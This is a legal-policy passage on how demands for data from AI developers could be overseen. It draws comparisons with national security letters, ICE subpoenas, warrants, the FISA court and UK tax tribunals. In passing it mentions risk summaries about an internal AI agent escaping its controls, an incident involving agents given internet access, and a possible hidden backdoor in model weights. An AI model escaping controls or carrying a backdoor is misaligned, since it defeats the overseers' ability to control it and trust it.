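The Constitution would still apply if the arrangement used a private verifier. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug and alcohol tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. A developer could argue that the amendment likewise applies to a verifier that it must admit by law, and could put that argument to a judge before paying any fine.

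The verifier also has a commercial reason to please the developer that hires it. The bill addresses this with conflict-of-interest rules and an annual report to Congress on the verifiers' independence. Nothing comparable protects a verifier from an Under Secretary who asks for too much.

### Compelled speech and trade secrets

Developers could challenge standing duties under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. The leading recent case is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report twice a year to the attorney general, who would publish the reports, on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment. It treated the reports as more than routine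 commercial disclosure because they made companies take positions on politically contested categories of speech. California later settled the case and agreed not to enforce those provisions.

Under the test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are much more lenient when a law makes a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. An incident report fits this test fairly well, since it mostly records what happened and when. A requirement to publish an assessment of whether a model might help someone build a biological weapon is more open to legal challenge, because the assessment contains judgements and predictions. However, both state laws let a developer set its own risk thresholds and describe its own methods, so neither state makes the developer adopt an official view.

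Keeping a report confidential does not by itself avoid a First Amendment problem. *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), another case about a California law, concerned a requirement that online businesses write assessments of whether their services might expose children to harmful content and give them to the state on request. The Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment applied even though the assessments were confidential, because the state was making companies judge the harmfulness of other people's speech. A summary of the risk that an internal AI agent will escape its controls is fairly different, so confidentiality and a safety purpose together should make it easier to defend. The compelled-speech objection does not apply to a company's existing logs, which the company wrote for its own reasons.

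Trade secrets raise a different objection, under the Fifth Amendment's rule that the government must pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), Monsanto challenged a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publish the safety data the company had submitted to get pesticides approved, and use the data when assessing rivals' applications. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that whether the EPA had taken them depended on what the law promised when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law promised confidentiality, so disclosing data submitted in that period could be a taking. After that, the law told applicants how the agency might use and publish their data, so a company that applied anyway had accepted those terms. Even where disclosure was a taking, Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards but could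 not block the disclosure.

California and New York have exempted incident reports and risk summaries from public-records requests. These exemptions resemble the promise of the 1970s, so a state that later published a developer's trade secrets from a report might have to compensate the developer.

A legislature might try to avoid this by warning developers in advance that it will publish, but a warning may not be enough. In *Monsanto*, the Court reasoned that the company had received a valuable benefit in return, which was permission to sell a dangerous product. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a similar benefit, and remarked that raisins are not dangerous pesticides. Developers would argue that a chatbot is also not a dangerous product, but a government that had passed a law about catastrophic risk would have a good answer,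 because the law would rest on the view that some AI systems are dangerous.

A trade secret reported in confidence keeps its value because competitors still do not know it. Cigarette makers, for instance, were already giving the US government a combined list of ingredients in confidence when Massachusetts demanded a list for each brand and reserved the right to publish it. Another federal appeals court held in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) that the Massachusetts law would take the companies' property without compensation.

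The AI statutes follow the same division. They require developers to report incidents to officials in confidence, and they let developers redact trade secrets from anything they must publish. Under the California and New York laws, developers must keep the unredacted text for five years but do not have to send it to anyone. The FRONTIER Act would require them to send the Under Secretary a full copy, so that an official could check whether the redactions were honest.

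### Questions after the report

Incident reports usually leave questions unanswered. The European Commission could ask OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November because the AI Act gives it the power to request information. The American statutes mostly require nothing after the first report. In California and New York, a developer that learns more about an incident "may" file an amended report but has no duty to do so.

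New York's office could narrow the gap by rule, since the act allows it to consider requiring "post-critical safety incident information". It might require every developer to send its logs and an explanation of the cause within 30 days. California's Office of Emergency Services has no similar power under SB 53. A general rule would still not cover the most useful questions, because they depend on the facts of one case and could not be written in advance. After the July attack, an investigator might have wanted to know who had approved the agents' access to the internet, or why nobody at OpenAI had connected the company's logs with Hugging Face's complaint.

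Someone therefore has to decide that a particular company must answer. The attorney general of either state could do so alone, using general investigative powers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could also get answers without outside approval, through an extra audit. New York's act requires each large developer to name three people to receive the state's inquiries, but does not oblige any of them to reply.

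## National security letters and other demands agencies approve themselves

A company that receives an FTC demand can talk about it, as Media Matters did. With a national security letter, the FBI can demand customer records and forbid the recipient to reveal that the letter exists. An FBI official signs it without a judge's prior approval. Four statutes authorise these letters, which can go to telephone companies, internet providers, banks and credit agencies. The FBI can use them to learn who holds an account, whom a person calls and how they spend money, but not to read emails or listen to calls.

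The statutes do not cover model weights, training details or a developer's incident reports. The FBI might try to use a letter to find out who holds a chatbot account, but the developer could dispute whether it provides an "electronic communication service". The letters are still some of the best evidence of what happens when an agency approves its own secret demands, because inspectors later reviewed the files.

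### How the FBI approves a letter

An agent drafts the national security letter and a memo explaining why the records are relevant to an investigation. A squad supervisor, the field office's lawyer and the office's deputy head review both documents. The head of the office then certifies that the records are relevant and signs the letter. This process involves more scrutiny than the FTC's statute requires, but all three reviewers work for the head of the office.

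Before October 2001, the records sought had to concern a foreign power or its agent, and only senior officials at headquarters could sign a national security letter. The Patriot Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, let the heads of all 56 field offices sign too, and required only that the records be relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or espionage. An agent can therefore request the records of someone nobody suspects, such as a person who once telephoned a suspect, but an investigation of an American still cannot rest solely on activities that the First Amendment protects.

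### What the inspectors found

In March 2006 Congress told the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General to look for misuse of the letters. The office published its findings in *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2007). Inspectors visited four field offices, selected 77 case files and checked the 293 letters in them against the statutes, the Attorney General's guidelines and FBI policy. They did not choose the files at random, so the error rates they found are only a rough guide to the rest of the FBI.

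Seventeen of the files contained a total of 22 possible violations, none of which the FBI had reported. FBI offices nationwide had reported only 26 in the same three years. Ten of the 22 were recipients' mistakes, such as sending records for longer periods than the FBI had asked for. Others were the FBI's, including demands for full credit reports in a spying case, although the statute allowed such demands only in terrorism cases. The inspectors found confusion about the rules but no deliberate lawbreaking.

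The FBI's internal lawyers were a weaker check than their formal role suggested. When a colleague asked 22 field office lawyers whether they would approve a particular request, some said they would for reasons unrelated to its merits. Senior FBI lawyers worried that field office lawyers were reluctant to second-guess their bosses. The Inspector General also thought agents could easily satisfy the relevance test, which left the lawyers few grounds to refuse a request.

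While investigating the London bombings of July 2005, the FBI sent a national security letter to a university in North Carolina demanding a student's housing, admissions and health records. The statute did not cover such records, and the university refused. The FBI then obtained them with a grand jury subpoena, which a prosecutor issues. The Inspector General learned of the episode from the press.

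The FBI responded by reviewing a random 10% of its national security investigations from 2003 to 2006. It found possible violations at a rate of 9.43%, compared with 7.5% in the Inspector General's smaller sample. But in *A Review of the FBI's Use of National Security Letters* (2008), the Inspector General rechecked files that the FBI's reviewers had passed as clean in three offices and found 15 more possible violations. He credited the FBI with "significant progress", including compulsory training, a new tracking system and a compliance office, but thought it was too early to say whether these would solve the problem.

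### Exigent letters

In the worst abuse, a counterterrorism unit at FBI headquarters bypassed the approval process. Between March 2003 and December 2005, it sent three telephone companies at least 739 "exigent letters" asking for records on about 3,000 numbers. The letters cited an emergency and promised that subpoenas would follow. None of the signers, some of whom were analysts, had authority to sign a national security letter.

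Many of the requests were not urgent, and some had no open investigation behind them. The inspectors checked 25 of the letters and could not confirm that the unit had sought a subpoena for any of them beforehand. FBI lawyers learned of the practice in late 2004 and spent nearly two years suggesting ways to fix it. They offered staff to speed up proper letters, but the unit never accepted the offer.

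The telephone companies had little reason to object. The FBI had contracts with all three for fast service, and the records were about their customers rather than the companies. The FBI even relied on the companies to keep track of whether a proper letter or subpoena had followed. Inspectors did not assess which officials were responsible until the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the FBI Use of Exigent Letters* (2010), seven years after the first of these letters.

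### How many letters the FBI sends

The FBI mostly counts requests instead of letters, because one letter can cover many accounts. Nine letters in a single 2004 investigation covered 11,100 telephone numbers. The table combines figures from the Inspector General and the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) by ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies.

| Year | Requests in national security letters |
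|---|---|
| 2000 | About 8,500 |
| 2003 | About 39,000 |
| 2004 | About 56,000 |
| 2005 | About 47,000 |
| 2006 | 49,425 |
| 2023 | 32,946 |
| 2024 | 37,267 |
| 2025 | 29,203 |

The early figures are too low. In the files they examined, the inspectors found 22% more requests than the FBI's database showed, and they estimated that the database was missing about 8,850 requests for 2003 to 2005. Congress had therefore been supervising the letters with inaccurate numbers.

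The FBI sent 8,865 national security letters in 2025, down from 10,854 the year before. According to a Justice Department letter to Congress (2026), the 2025 requests covered roughly 7,500 people, some of whom the FBI may have counted more than once. Neither source for these figures gives the number of letters that carried a gag or the number of recipients who objected. *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (2024) describes scanned documents, changing formats and inconsistencies in the published data that hinder audits inside and outside government.

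### Gag orders in court

The 1986 statute on telephone and internet records permanently barred recipients from telling anyone about a letter, and it mentioned no right to consult a lawyer or go to court. In 2004 Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a letter and sued as "John Doe". In *Doe v. Ashcroft* (2004), a federal judge held that the FBI's use of the letters violated the Fourth Amendment because it effectively stopped recipients from going to court. He also held that the permanent gag violated the First Amendment.

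Congress changed the law in 2006, while the government's appeal was pending. Recipients could consult a lawyer and ask a judge to cancel an unreasonable demand. A gag would apply only if an official certified that disclosure might cause harm, such as interfering with an investigation. But judges had to accept certifications by certain senior officials unless made in bad faith. The FBI still imposed a gag in 97% of the 375 letters the Inspector General sampled from the months after the change. In 5% of the sample, the FBI's internal memos gave too little justification.

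In *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), the federal appeals court in New York struck down the rule that judges must accept these certifications. It also shifted the burden of starting a case to the government, which would have 30 days to go to court and justify a gag if the recipient objected within ten days. The FBI had by then dropped its demand for Merrill's records, so the court ruled only on the gag. Merrill could not fully describe what the FBI had wanted until late 2015.

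The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 wrote much of this procedure into law. It also barred the FBI from using the letters for bulk collection, required it to review old gag orders and let companies publish rough totals. In 2017 a federal appeals court in California upheld the revised gag rules. Google's *US national security* page still reports the number of requests only in bands such as 0–499, and a court dismissed Twitter's lawsuit over these reporting limits in 2020.

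Automattic's *National Security* page commits the company, which owns WordPress.com, to using the objection procedure for every letter it receives, so that a judge reviews every gag. This requires very little of a company. But the judge considers only whether the company may speak about the letter. Nobody outside the FBI reviews the demand for records unless the company brings a separate challenge.

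### Homeland security subpoenas

People who find out about a demand for their data may be able to challenge it in court. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can issue administrative subpoenas, which its own officials sign without a judge's approval. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that the department had sent technology companies hundreds of subpoenas to identify accounts that criticised or tracked ICE. According to The Daily Beast's *DHS Orders Tech Giants to Unmask Anti-ICE Accounts*, the department has argued in court that it needs the information to protect its officers. Some companies complied, while others warned their users and gave them 10 to 14 days to go to court.

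*A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies* (Trujillo, 2026) collects known cases for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. One subpoena concerned a retired man in Philadelphia who had emailed criticism to a government prosecutor. Others sought to identify the owners of accounts that reported immigration raids. EFF considers the list an undercount, since most cases become public only if the company reports the subpoena or a user learns of it and challenges it.

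The department withdrew its demand in all but one of the listed cases where users sued over their subpoenas, and the remaining case had no recorded outcome. The department also dropped several subpoenas after Reddit asked questions or objected. By contrast, T-Mobile handed over data about a Minnesota journalist and others on the date of the summons. In another case, ICE withdrew its demand without explanation almost as soon as the user's lawyers challenged it, according to their press release, CLDC's *DHS Withdraws Summons in Resounding Win for First Amendment Rights*.

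### Why a withdrawn demand leaves no ruling

US federal courts decide only live disputes. A user who challenges a subpoena usually asks a judge to cancel it, so if the agency withdraws it, the case becomes moot because there is nothing left to decide. A court can sometimes continue if the agency is likely to repeat its conduct, but one user may struggle to prove that the agency will target them again.

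The FTC also avoided a ruling by withdrawing its demand to Media Matters, but it promised not to send a similar one. The anonymous plaintiff in *Doe v. DHS* received no assurance that the department had no other demands outstanding or would not investigate him later, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Uses Administrative Subpoenas to Obtain Personal Data from Critics*. His lawyers knew of four similar cases.

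The department therefore withdraws demands it might lose in court but keeps the records it got from companies that never objected. In 2017, Twitter sued over a subpoena for the identity of a government critic, and the government withdrew that subpoena too.

Grand jury subpoenas, which carry heavier penalties for refusal, replaced two of the withdrawn subpoenas on EFF's list. Raw Story's *'Shocked and scared'* (2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union filed a class action in November 2026 over Justice Department demands for critics' identities, which the ACLU calls a "bad-faith investigation". A class action could make it harder to end the dispute by withdrawing one person's subpoena.

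### Inspectors and companies as checks

An outsider can catch a bad demand by reading it before the agency sends it or by complaining afterwards. When an agency approves its own demands, no outsider reads them first, and a gag stops the recipient from speaking or at least keeps the affected customer from finding out. No outsider reviewed Homeland Security's subpoenas in advance, but users sometimes found out about them, and the department then repeatedly backed down. Merrill was gagged and had to sue for the right to speak.

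Defenders of national security letters reply that the system did catch its mistakes. Grossman and Stimson (2008), in *National Security Letters*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, pointed to the progress that the Inspector General had found. The Inspector General's work did expose the exigent letters and lead to better controls. But it began only after Congress ordered it, more than four years after the Patriot Act, and it relied on poor records. Three of the four field offices had kept no signed copies of their letters. Inspectors general are also easier to dismiss than judges. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, although not the Justice Department's. Finally, inspection after disclosure suits telephone records better than model weights, which nobody can recall after a leak.

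A more promising reply is that leading AI developers can afford to sue, and would have a strong reason to fight a demand for weights because the weights are their own property. Large companies do sometimes resist. Hindustan Times' *Tech Giants Ramp Up Resistance to ICE* reported in October 2026 that Google and Meta were challenging broad requests and delaying some replies. But Google executives feared that the administration would retaliate with more demands, and the company was still fighting federal antitrust cases. The resistance grew as executives anticipated that Democrats might win Congress and question them about cooperating.

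AI developers have similar reasons for caution, and they are less likely to fight a demand for customers' conversations than one for their own model weights. A secret demand for incident logs could therefore succeed without anyone objecting.

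## Prior approval by a judge

The FBI can send a national security letter without anyone outside the bureau reading it first, but it normally needs a judge's approval to search a house or tap a telephone. Approval by a judge is the most familiar kind of prior approval, and researchers and inspectors have collected a good deal of evidence about how many problems judges catch.

### How a warrant works

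An officer who wants a search warrant submits an affidavit, a sworn written statement of facts. The judge may issue the warrant only if the affidavit shows probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing the search will find evidence of a crime. The warrant must also state where officers may search and what they may take, so the judge can narrow a request that goes further than the facts support. The judge hears only from the officer, and the person affected usually finds out when the police arrive.

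Police can get a warrant for the records of a company they do not suspect of anything, so they could use one to obtain a customer's conversations from an AI developer. Criminal warrants suit a regulator less well, because many AI incidents involve no crime. The Supreme Court set a looser standard for safety inspectors in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). It held that they needed a warrant if an employer refused to let them in, but could get one by showing that they had chosen the workplace under a neutral plan. A legislature could write a similar test for AI, which might require an agency to show that an incident had happened and that the developer's logs would help to explain it.

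A judge's approval can also let prosecutors use evidence from an illegal search. US courts normally exclude such evidence, but the "good-faith exception" allows it if officers reasonably relied on a warrant that later proved invalid. Tokson and Gentithes (2025), in *The Reality of the Good Faith Exception*, argue that the exception encourages police and prosecutors to stretch old laws to new kinds of data, and to collect as much as they can before a court requires a warrant. The same could happen with chatbot logs, which are also a new kind of data.

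### How closely judges read

Utah launched an electronic warrant system in 2008, after a case about how quickly alcohol disappears from a suspect's blood. An officer can apply online at any hour, and the judge on duty gets an alert. The system records when the judge opens each affidavit and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses those times to study 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020.

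Judges approved 93% of the applications at the first attempt and 98% eventually, excluding those that police withdrew. The median review took about three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. Applications for blood tests of drunk drivers follow a standard form, but excluding them lengthened the median approval time by only 21 seconds. The researchers estimated that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock night-time raid on the basis of almost 2,700 words of dense facts.

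A high approval rate doesn't prove that judges are careless. Probable cause is a low bar, and officers who understand it may rarely submit a weak application. De Figueiredo and colleagues had no independent measure of how many applications deserved approval, and they could not get the text of rejected ones. They read a random sample of 231 approved warrants and found several with thin grounds. One allowed officers to take DNA from two people after a stolen gun was found in their car, but it gave no explanation of what the DNA would show. In a separate sample of very fast approvals, a judge spent 39 seconds on a warrant to seize "a rose gold iPhone" that did not name the phone's owner.

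Utah's judiciary rejects the findings. It told the researchers about errors in the data almost a year before publication, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), and its own figures show that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. The two results may conflict less than they seem, because a few very long reviews raise an average but barely change a median. The researchers' own average was about nine minutes, even after they removed the most extreme cases.

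The judges in the study each handled about 280 applications, alongside bail decisions and protective orders. A judge who saw only a few demands a year for AI developers' records would have more time for each. But differences between judges might matter as much as workload. Some Utah judges were 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve a warrant than colleagues in the same district, and police officers described holding back an application until a friendlier judge came on duty. Former prosecutors approved fewer warrants than other judges, which surprised the researchers. They suggested that preparing warrants and defending them in court might change how a judge reads one. Few judges have worked with AI systems, but if the researchers are right, those who have might be harder to mislead about them.

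Utah's system also weakens the case for letting agencies approve their own demands to save time, since an officer can get a decision from an on-call judge within minutes.

### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is the closest thing the United States has to a specialist judge for secret demands. Congress created it in 1978 under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The Chief Justice chooses its eleven members from the federal district judges, and a separate panel of three judges hears appeals. The court works mostly in secret and usually hears only the government.

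The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves some surveillance one order at a time. To tap a telephone or search a home in the United States, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses the line or the premises. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise the surveillance or search immediately but must apply to the court within seven days. According to ODNI, the court refused in January 2025 to let the FBI use a classified technique because the government had not shown that foreign agents were using each place the FBI wanted to monitor. The court's individual orders covered an estimated 606 targets that year.

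Under Section 702 of the act, which dates from 2008, the court instead approves categories of foreign intelligence and a set of rules, without seeing a list of targets. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit both to the court once a year in a certification. The rules cover choosing targets, searching the results and deciding what to keep. The agencies then choose the foreigners abroad whose messages they want. The Director's office estimates that they chose 349,823 in 2025.

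Under section 702, the Attorney General or the Director issues the order to a company, according to Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline For Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026). KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) explains that the company can challenge the order before the court, which has 30 days to decide, but risks a fine of $250,000 a day if it refuses to comply.

Yearly approval lets a judge examine how an agency treats information after obtaining it, which ordinary warrants mostly don't cover. In February 2025 the court refused a new certification on drug trafficking because it found that the NSA's and CIA's rules did not spell out the act's stricter test for information about Americans. The government rewrote the rules, and the court approved them in April. A judge could review a regulator's rules for storing model weights in the same way.

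Yearly approval is weak because the court relies heavily on agencies to report their own mistakes. In March 2026 the court objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the written justifications and records the law requires, according to press reports cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The agencies did not log these filters as searches, so they were left out of both the audits and the yearly count, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* The court still approved another year of collection. The government had until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary of its legal conclusions, and two senators complained in late October that it had published neither.

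Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the March approval allows collection to continue until March 2027. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), Congress had not decided by mid-November whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill. Campaigners want any renewal to require a warrant before officials search the collected data for information about Americans.

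### What the approval rate leaves out

Critics have long called the court a rubber stamp. In 2002 the court approved 1,226 of the government's 1,228 applications for surveillance and searches and modified the other two, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2003). The government appealed both modifications.

Recent figures look similar if one counts only final applications. The Justice Department reported that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, and changed the proposed orders in eight. But since 2015 Congress has required the courts to publish their own count, in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. That count starts with the 257 proposed applications for surveillance or searches that the court received in 2025. The court granted 157 of the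 proposed orders, modified 82, denied 15 in part and rejected three applications outright, so it changed or refused 39% of the government's initial requests.

The counts differ because only the courts' count includes changes made before the final application. The government must send the court a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision, and it may rewrite or abandon the application after the court raises questions. Defenders of the court are therefore right that the near-perfect approval rate for final applications is misleading.

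The higher figure also counts an order that the judge cut in half the same way as one to which the judge added a reporting deadline. It does not show whether the facts in the applications were true.

### The Carter Page applications

The FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, was the best test of whether the court could detect false or missing facts. The FBI suspected Page of working with Russian intelligence. The court approved the surveillance in October 2016 and renewed it three times in 2017, with a different judge signing each order.

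In December 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General reported that the applications contained at least 17 significant errors or omissions. For example, the FBI did not tell the court that Page had for several years been an approved contact of another US agency and had told it about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. When a Justice Department lawyer asked about this relationship while drafting the first application, an FBI agent wrongly played it down. Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email to state that Page had not been a source. He later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. The renewals also left out an interview that had cast doubt on one of the FBI's main sources of allegations against Page.

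The Justice Department later accepted that the last two orders had lacked probable cause. None of the four judges had found the problems, and they probably could not have, because the missing facts were in FBI files and Page did not know that anyone was applying to watch him.

The Inspector General then checked whether Page's case was unusual. FBI rules required agents to keep a file of documents supporting every factual statement in an application. He chose 29 applications from eight field offices and reported in March 2020 that the FBI could not find the file for four of them. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or statements without proper support, an average of about 20 each. The Justice Department reviewed the same applications and told the court that only a few errors were material and that none invalidated an order. That is reassuring about the outcomes, but the Inspector General's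 findings show that the accuracy of an application depended on the agency's own checks before the judge read it.

Congress tried to strengthen those checks in 2024. Every application must now include a certificate that it is accurate and complete, along with any evidence the applicant knows of that may favour the target, according to ODNI. The applicant must identify and corroborate information from political sources, and the court must appoint lawyers to review surveillance applications. These rules make a deliberate omission riskier for the official responsible, but they do not give the judge another source of facts.

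### Phone records in bulk

The court has also approved a much broader use of a power than its wording seemed to allow. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask the court to order a business to hand over "any tangible things" that were relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. In May 2006 a judge accepted the government's argument that the records of nearly all Americans' calls were relevant because analysts needed to search the whole collection to find unknown contacts of terrorists. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

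Over the next seven years, more than a dozen judges renewed the programme over 30 times. No judge wrote a full opinion explaining why the statute allowed it until August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the programme. By then no telephone company had challenged an order. The companies were handing over records about their customers, who did not know about the programme.

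The judges did limit analysts to searching the records for numbers that they had reasonable suspicion to link to terrorism. In early 2009 the government admitted that it had been checking incoming records every day against a list of about 17,800 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 met that test. Judge Reggie Walton found that the government had repeatedly given the court inaccurate descriptions of this practice, and for several months he made the NSA seek approval for individual searches. The court could discipline the agency once it learned the truth, but by then it had been approving the programme on false information for more than two years.

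A court that heard both sides reached a different result. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, sued as a customer of one of the telephone companies, and in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015) a federal appeals court held that "relevant" did not cover everyone's calls. Hearing from an opponent did not guarantee that result, since the trial judge had also heard the ACLU and ruled for the government, but it did bring the arguments against the programme before a judge.

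Congress responded with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which banned bulk collection and required the government to name a "specific selection term", such as an account or an address. Section 215 expired in March 2020, and an older version of the power replaced it. The ban on bulk collection still allows some large collections. The Justice Department reported that in 2025 the court approved three applications for business records, two of which did not specify an individual, account or personal device. ODNI reported that the data agencies collected under this power contained 268,369 identifiers, such as telephone numbers, up from 63,260 the year before.

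The main test for an FTC demand is also whether the material is "relevant". A judge applying that test to demands for AI incident data might accept that every log of a model's activity was relevant, because nobody could know in advance which log would reveal the cause of the incident.

### Outside lawyers for the court

The 2015 act also gave the surveillance court a partial substitute for an opposing party. The court must appoint an outside adviser, known as an *amicus curiae* ("friend of the court"), when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. An amicus may argue for privacy or civil liberties, and can also be an expert in communications technology. Since 2024 the court has been able to appoint several for one case.

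In 2006, an amicus might have questioned the reading of "relevant". An amicus would have helped Page less, because the applications to surveil him turned mainly on facts and the FBI had omitted the important ones. An amicus also has no client to supply information and cannot appeal against the court's decision.

For demands on AI developers, technical expertise may matter more than legal expertise. If an agency asked for a copy of a model's weights, an expert could tell the judge whether testing through the developer's own interface would answer the same question. A judge who read only the agency's affidavit could not easily know whether a lesser order would be enough.

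### Judges who hear both sides

The dispute over ChatGPT logs in *The New York Times v. OpenAI* shows how a judge handles a demand for information when the holder can respond. The logs went to private parties in a copyright lawsuit, so this was not compelled disclosure in the strict sense, but they were much like what a regulator might want after an incident.

The Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had used its articles to train models that could reproduce them. Other news organisations brought similar claims. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who was managing the exchange of evidence, ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises. The judge refused to let a ChatGPT user join the case to protect his own conversations. OpenAI's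 duty to preserve new logs ended in late September.

The news organisations at first wanted a sample of 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, and they accepted. OpenAI then proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work, arguing that more than 99.99% of the logs had nothing to do with the case. The plaintiffs replied that they needed the whole sample to test OpenAI's defence that its use of their articles was fair.

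Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs in the sample on 7 November 2025 and refused in December to reconsider. She reasoned that the conversations without copied articles were also relevant to the defence. She relied on three protections for users: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI held, OpenAI would remove identifying details before handing it over, and a court order already restricted who could see confidential evidence and how they could use it. OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He held that Wang did not have to choose the least intrusive option, and he distinguished the logs from secret wiretaps because users had chosen to send their messages to OpenAI.

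OpenAI lost, but the demand had shrunk by five-sixths before the judge ruled, and both sides had been able to argue about the conditions placed on the logs. The judge also knew about OpenAI's proposed alternative and had to explain why she rejected it. In a one-sided hearing, only an unusually candid agency would have told her about that alternative.

Hearing both sides also has drawbacks. The argument over the sample lasted months, which would be too long for an investigator trying to stop an attack. OpenAI argued for its users' privacy, which also suited its own defence, but the users had no part in the decision. Removing names does not always hide who wrote a conversation, because people describe their jobs, families and illnesses to chatbots.

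### Judging a demand to a developer

Judges are most dependable on questions they can answer from the statute and the application. These include whether the agency has the power to make the demand (for example, whether the AI Act covers incidents that began during testing) and whether it asks for too much. A judge needs no technical training to ask why an agency investigating one week's attack wants a year of logs. The surveillance court modified 82 orders in 2025, which suggests that judges press such points when they have time and legal staff.

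Judges do much worse at assessing whether the facts are true and whether the agency needs what it asks for, because everything they know comes from the applicant. An agency applying for model weights might state that outside testers had failed to find a hidden backdoor without mentioning that they had spent only two days looking, which the developer would know but the judge would not.

The simplest remedy is to tell the developer and hear its objections. Police keep a search secret because a suspect could destroy the evidence, but an order to preserve records would usually address that risk with a developer. Secrecy is easier to justify if the agency suspects that the developer's executives are hiding an incident, or if an employee may be working for a foreign state. In those cases the judge could hear the agency alone, appoint a technical expert to question the application, and let the developer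 contest the order before the agency opens the files.

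## Tribunals that approve demands or hear appeals

A tribunal does much the same work as a court, but only in particular areas of law. The UK's First-tier Tribunal hears appeals against government decisions on matters such as tax, immigration and data protection, and the Upper Tribunal hears appeals from it on points of law. Judges can sit with specialists, so an accountant may help decide a tax case. The procedure is less formal than a court's, people often appear without a lawyer, and in most tax cases the losing side does not pay the winner's costs. The lower cost would matter most to small organisations that receive demands, such as outside testers of AI models.

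The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, has only lawyers as members, according to *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal* by Singh, its former president. It can get scientific and technical help from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who has a panel of advisers. A tribunal for AI disclosure demands could get help from engineers in the same way or appoint them as members.

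A tribunal can approve a demand before the agency serves it or hear the recipient's appeal afterwards. UK tax law has used both methods. In 2021 Parliament dropped prior approval for one kind of notice, so comparing figures from before and after gives a rough idea of the effect of prior approval.

### Tax notices that need approval

Schedule 36 of the Finance Act 2008 lets HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, demand documents that it reasonably requires to check someone's tax. HMRC can send a notice to the taxpayer without outside approval, and the taxpayer can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. If HMRC wants documents from someone else, such as a supplier or an accountant, it needs the taxpayer's consent or the tribunal's approval.

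The tribunal may approve a notice only if it is satisfied that the tax officer is justified in sending it. HMRC must normally first tell whoever holds the documents what it wants, hear any objections and summarise them for the tribunal, so the tribunal learns of them through the authority that wants the documents. Neither the holder nor the taxpayer has a right to attend the hearing. A group of taxpayers under investigation in Australia challenged this procedure in *Derrin Brother Properties* (2016) and lost in the Court of Appeal. The court thought that full hearings for everyone affected could frustrate tax investigations.

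Prior approval also removes the recipient's right to appeal against the notice. HMRC can choose to seek approval even for a notice to the taxpayer, as the law firm CMS explains in *Financial institution notices*. A tax officer who expects a challenge may therefore prefer a one-sided approval hearing to a two-sided appeal. A statute that required a tribunal to approve demands to AI developers could avoid this problem by keeping the right of appeal.

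### Why Parliament dropped approval for banks

The Finance Act 2021 created the financial institution notice, which HMRC can send to a bank without the approval of the taxpayer or the tribunal. The change followed international pressure to share tax information faster. International standards give the UK six months to answer a foreign tax authority's request about a bank account, but according to HMRC (2020), replies took 12 months on average if they required a notice to a third party. An international review had found that the process unduly delayed the exchange of information. As far as the government knew, no other country required a judge's or taxpayer's approval.

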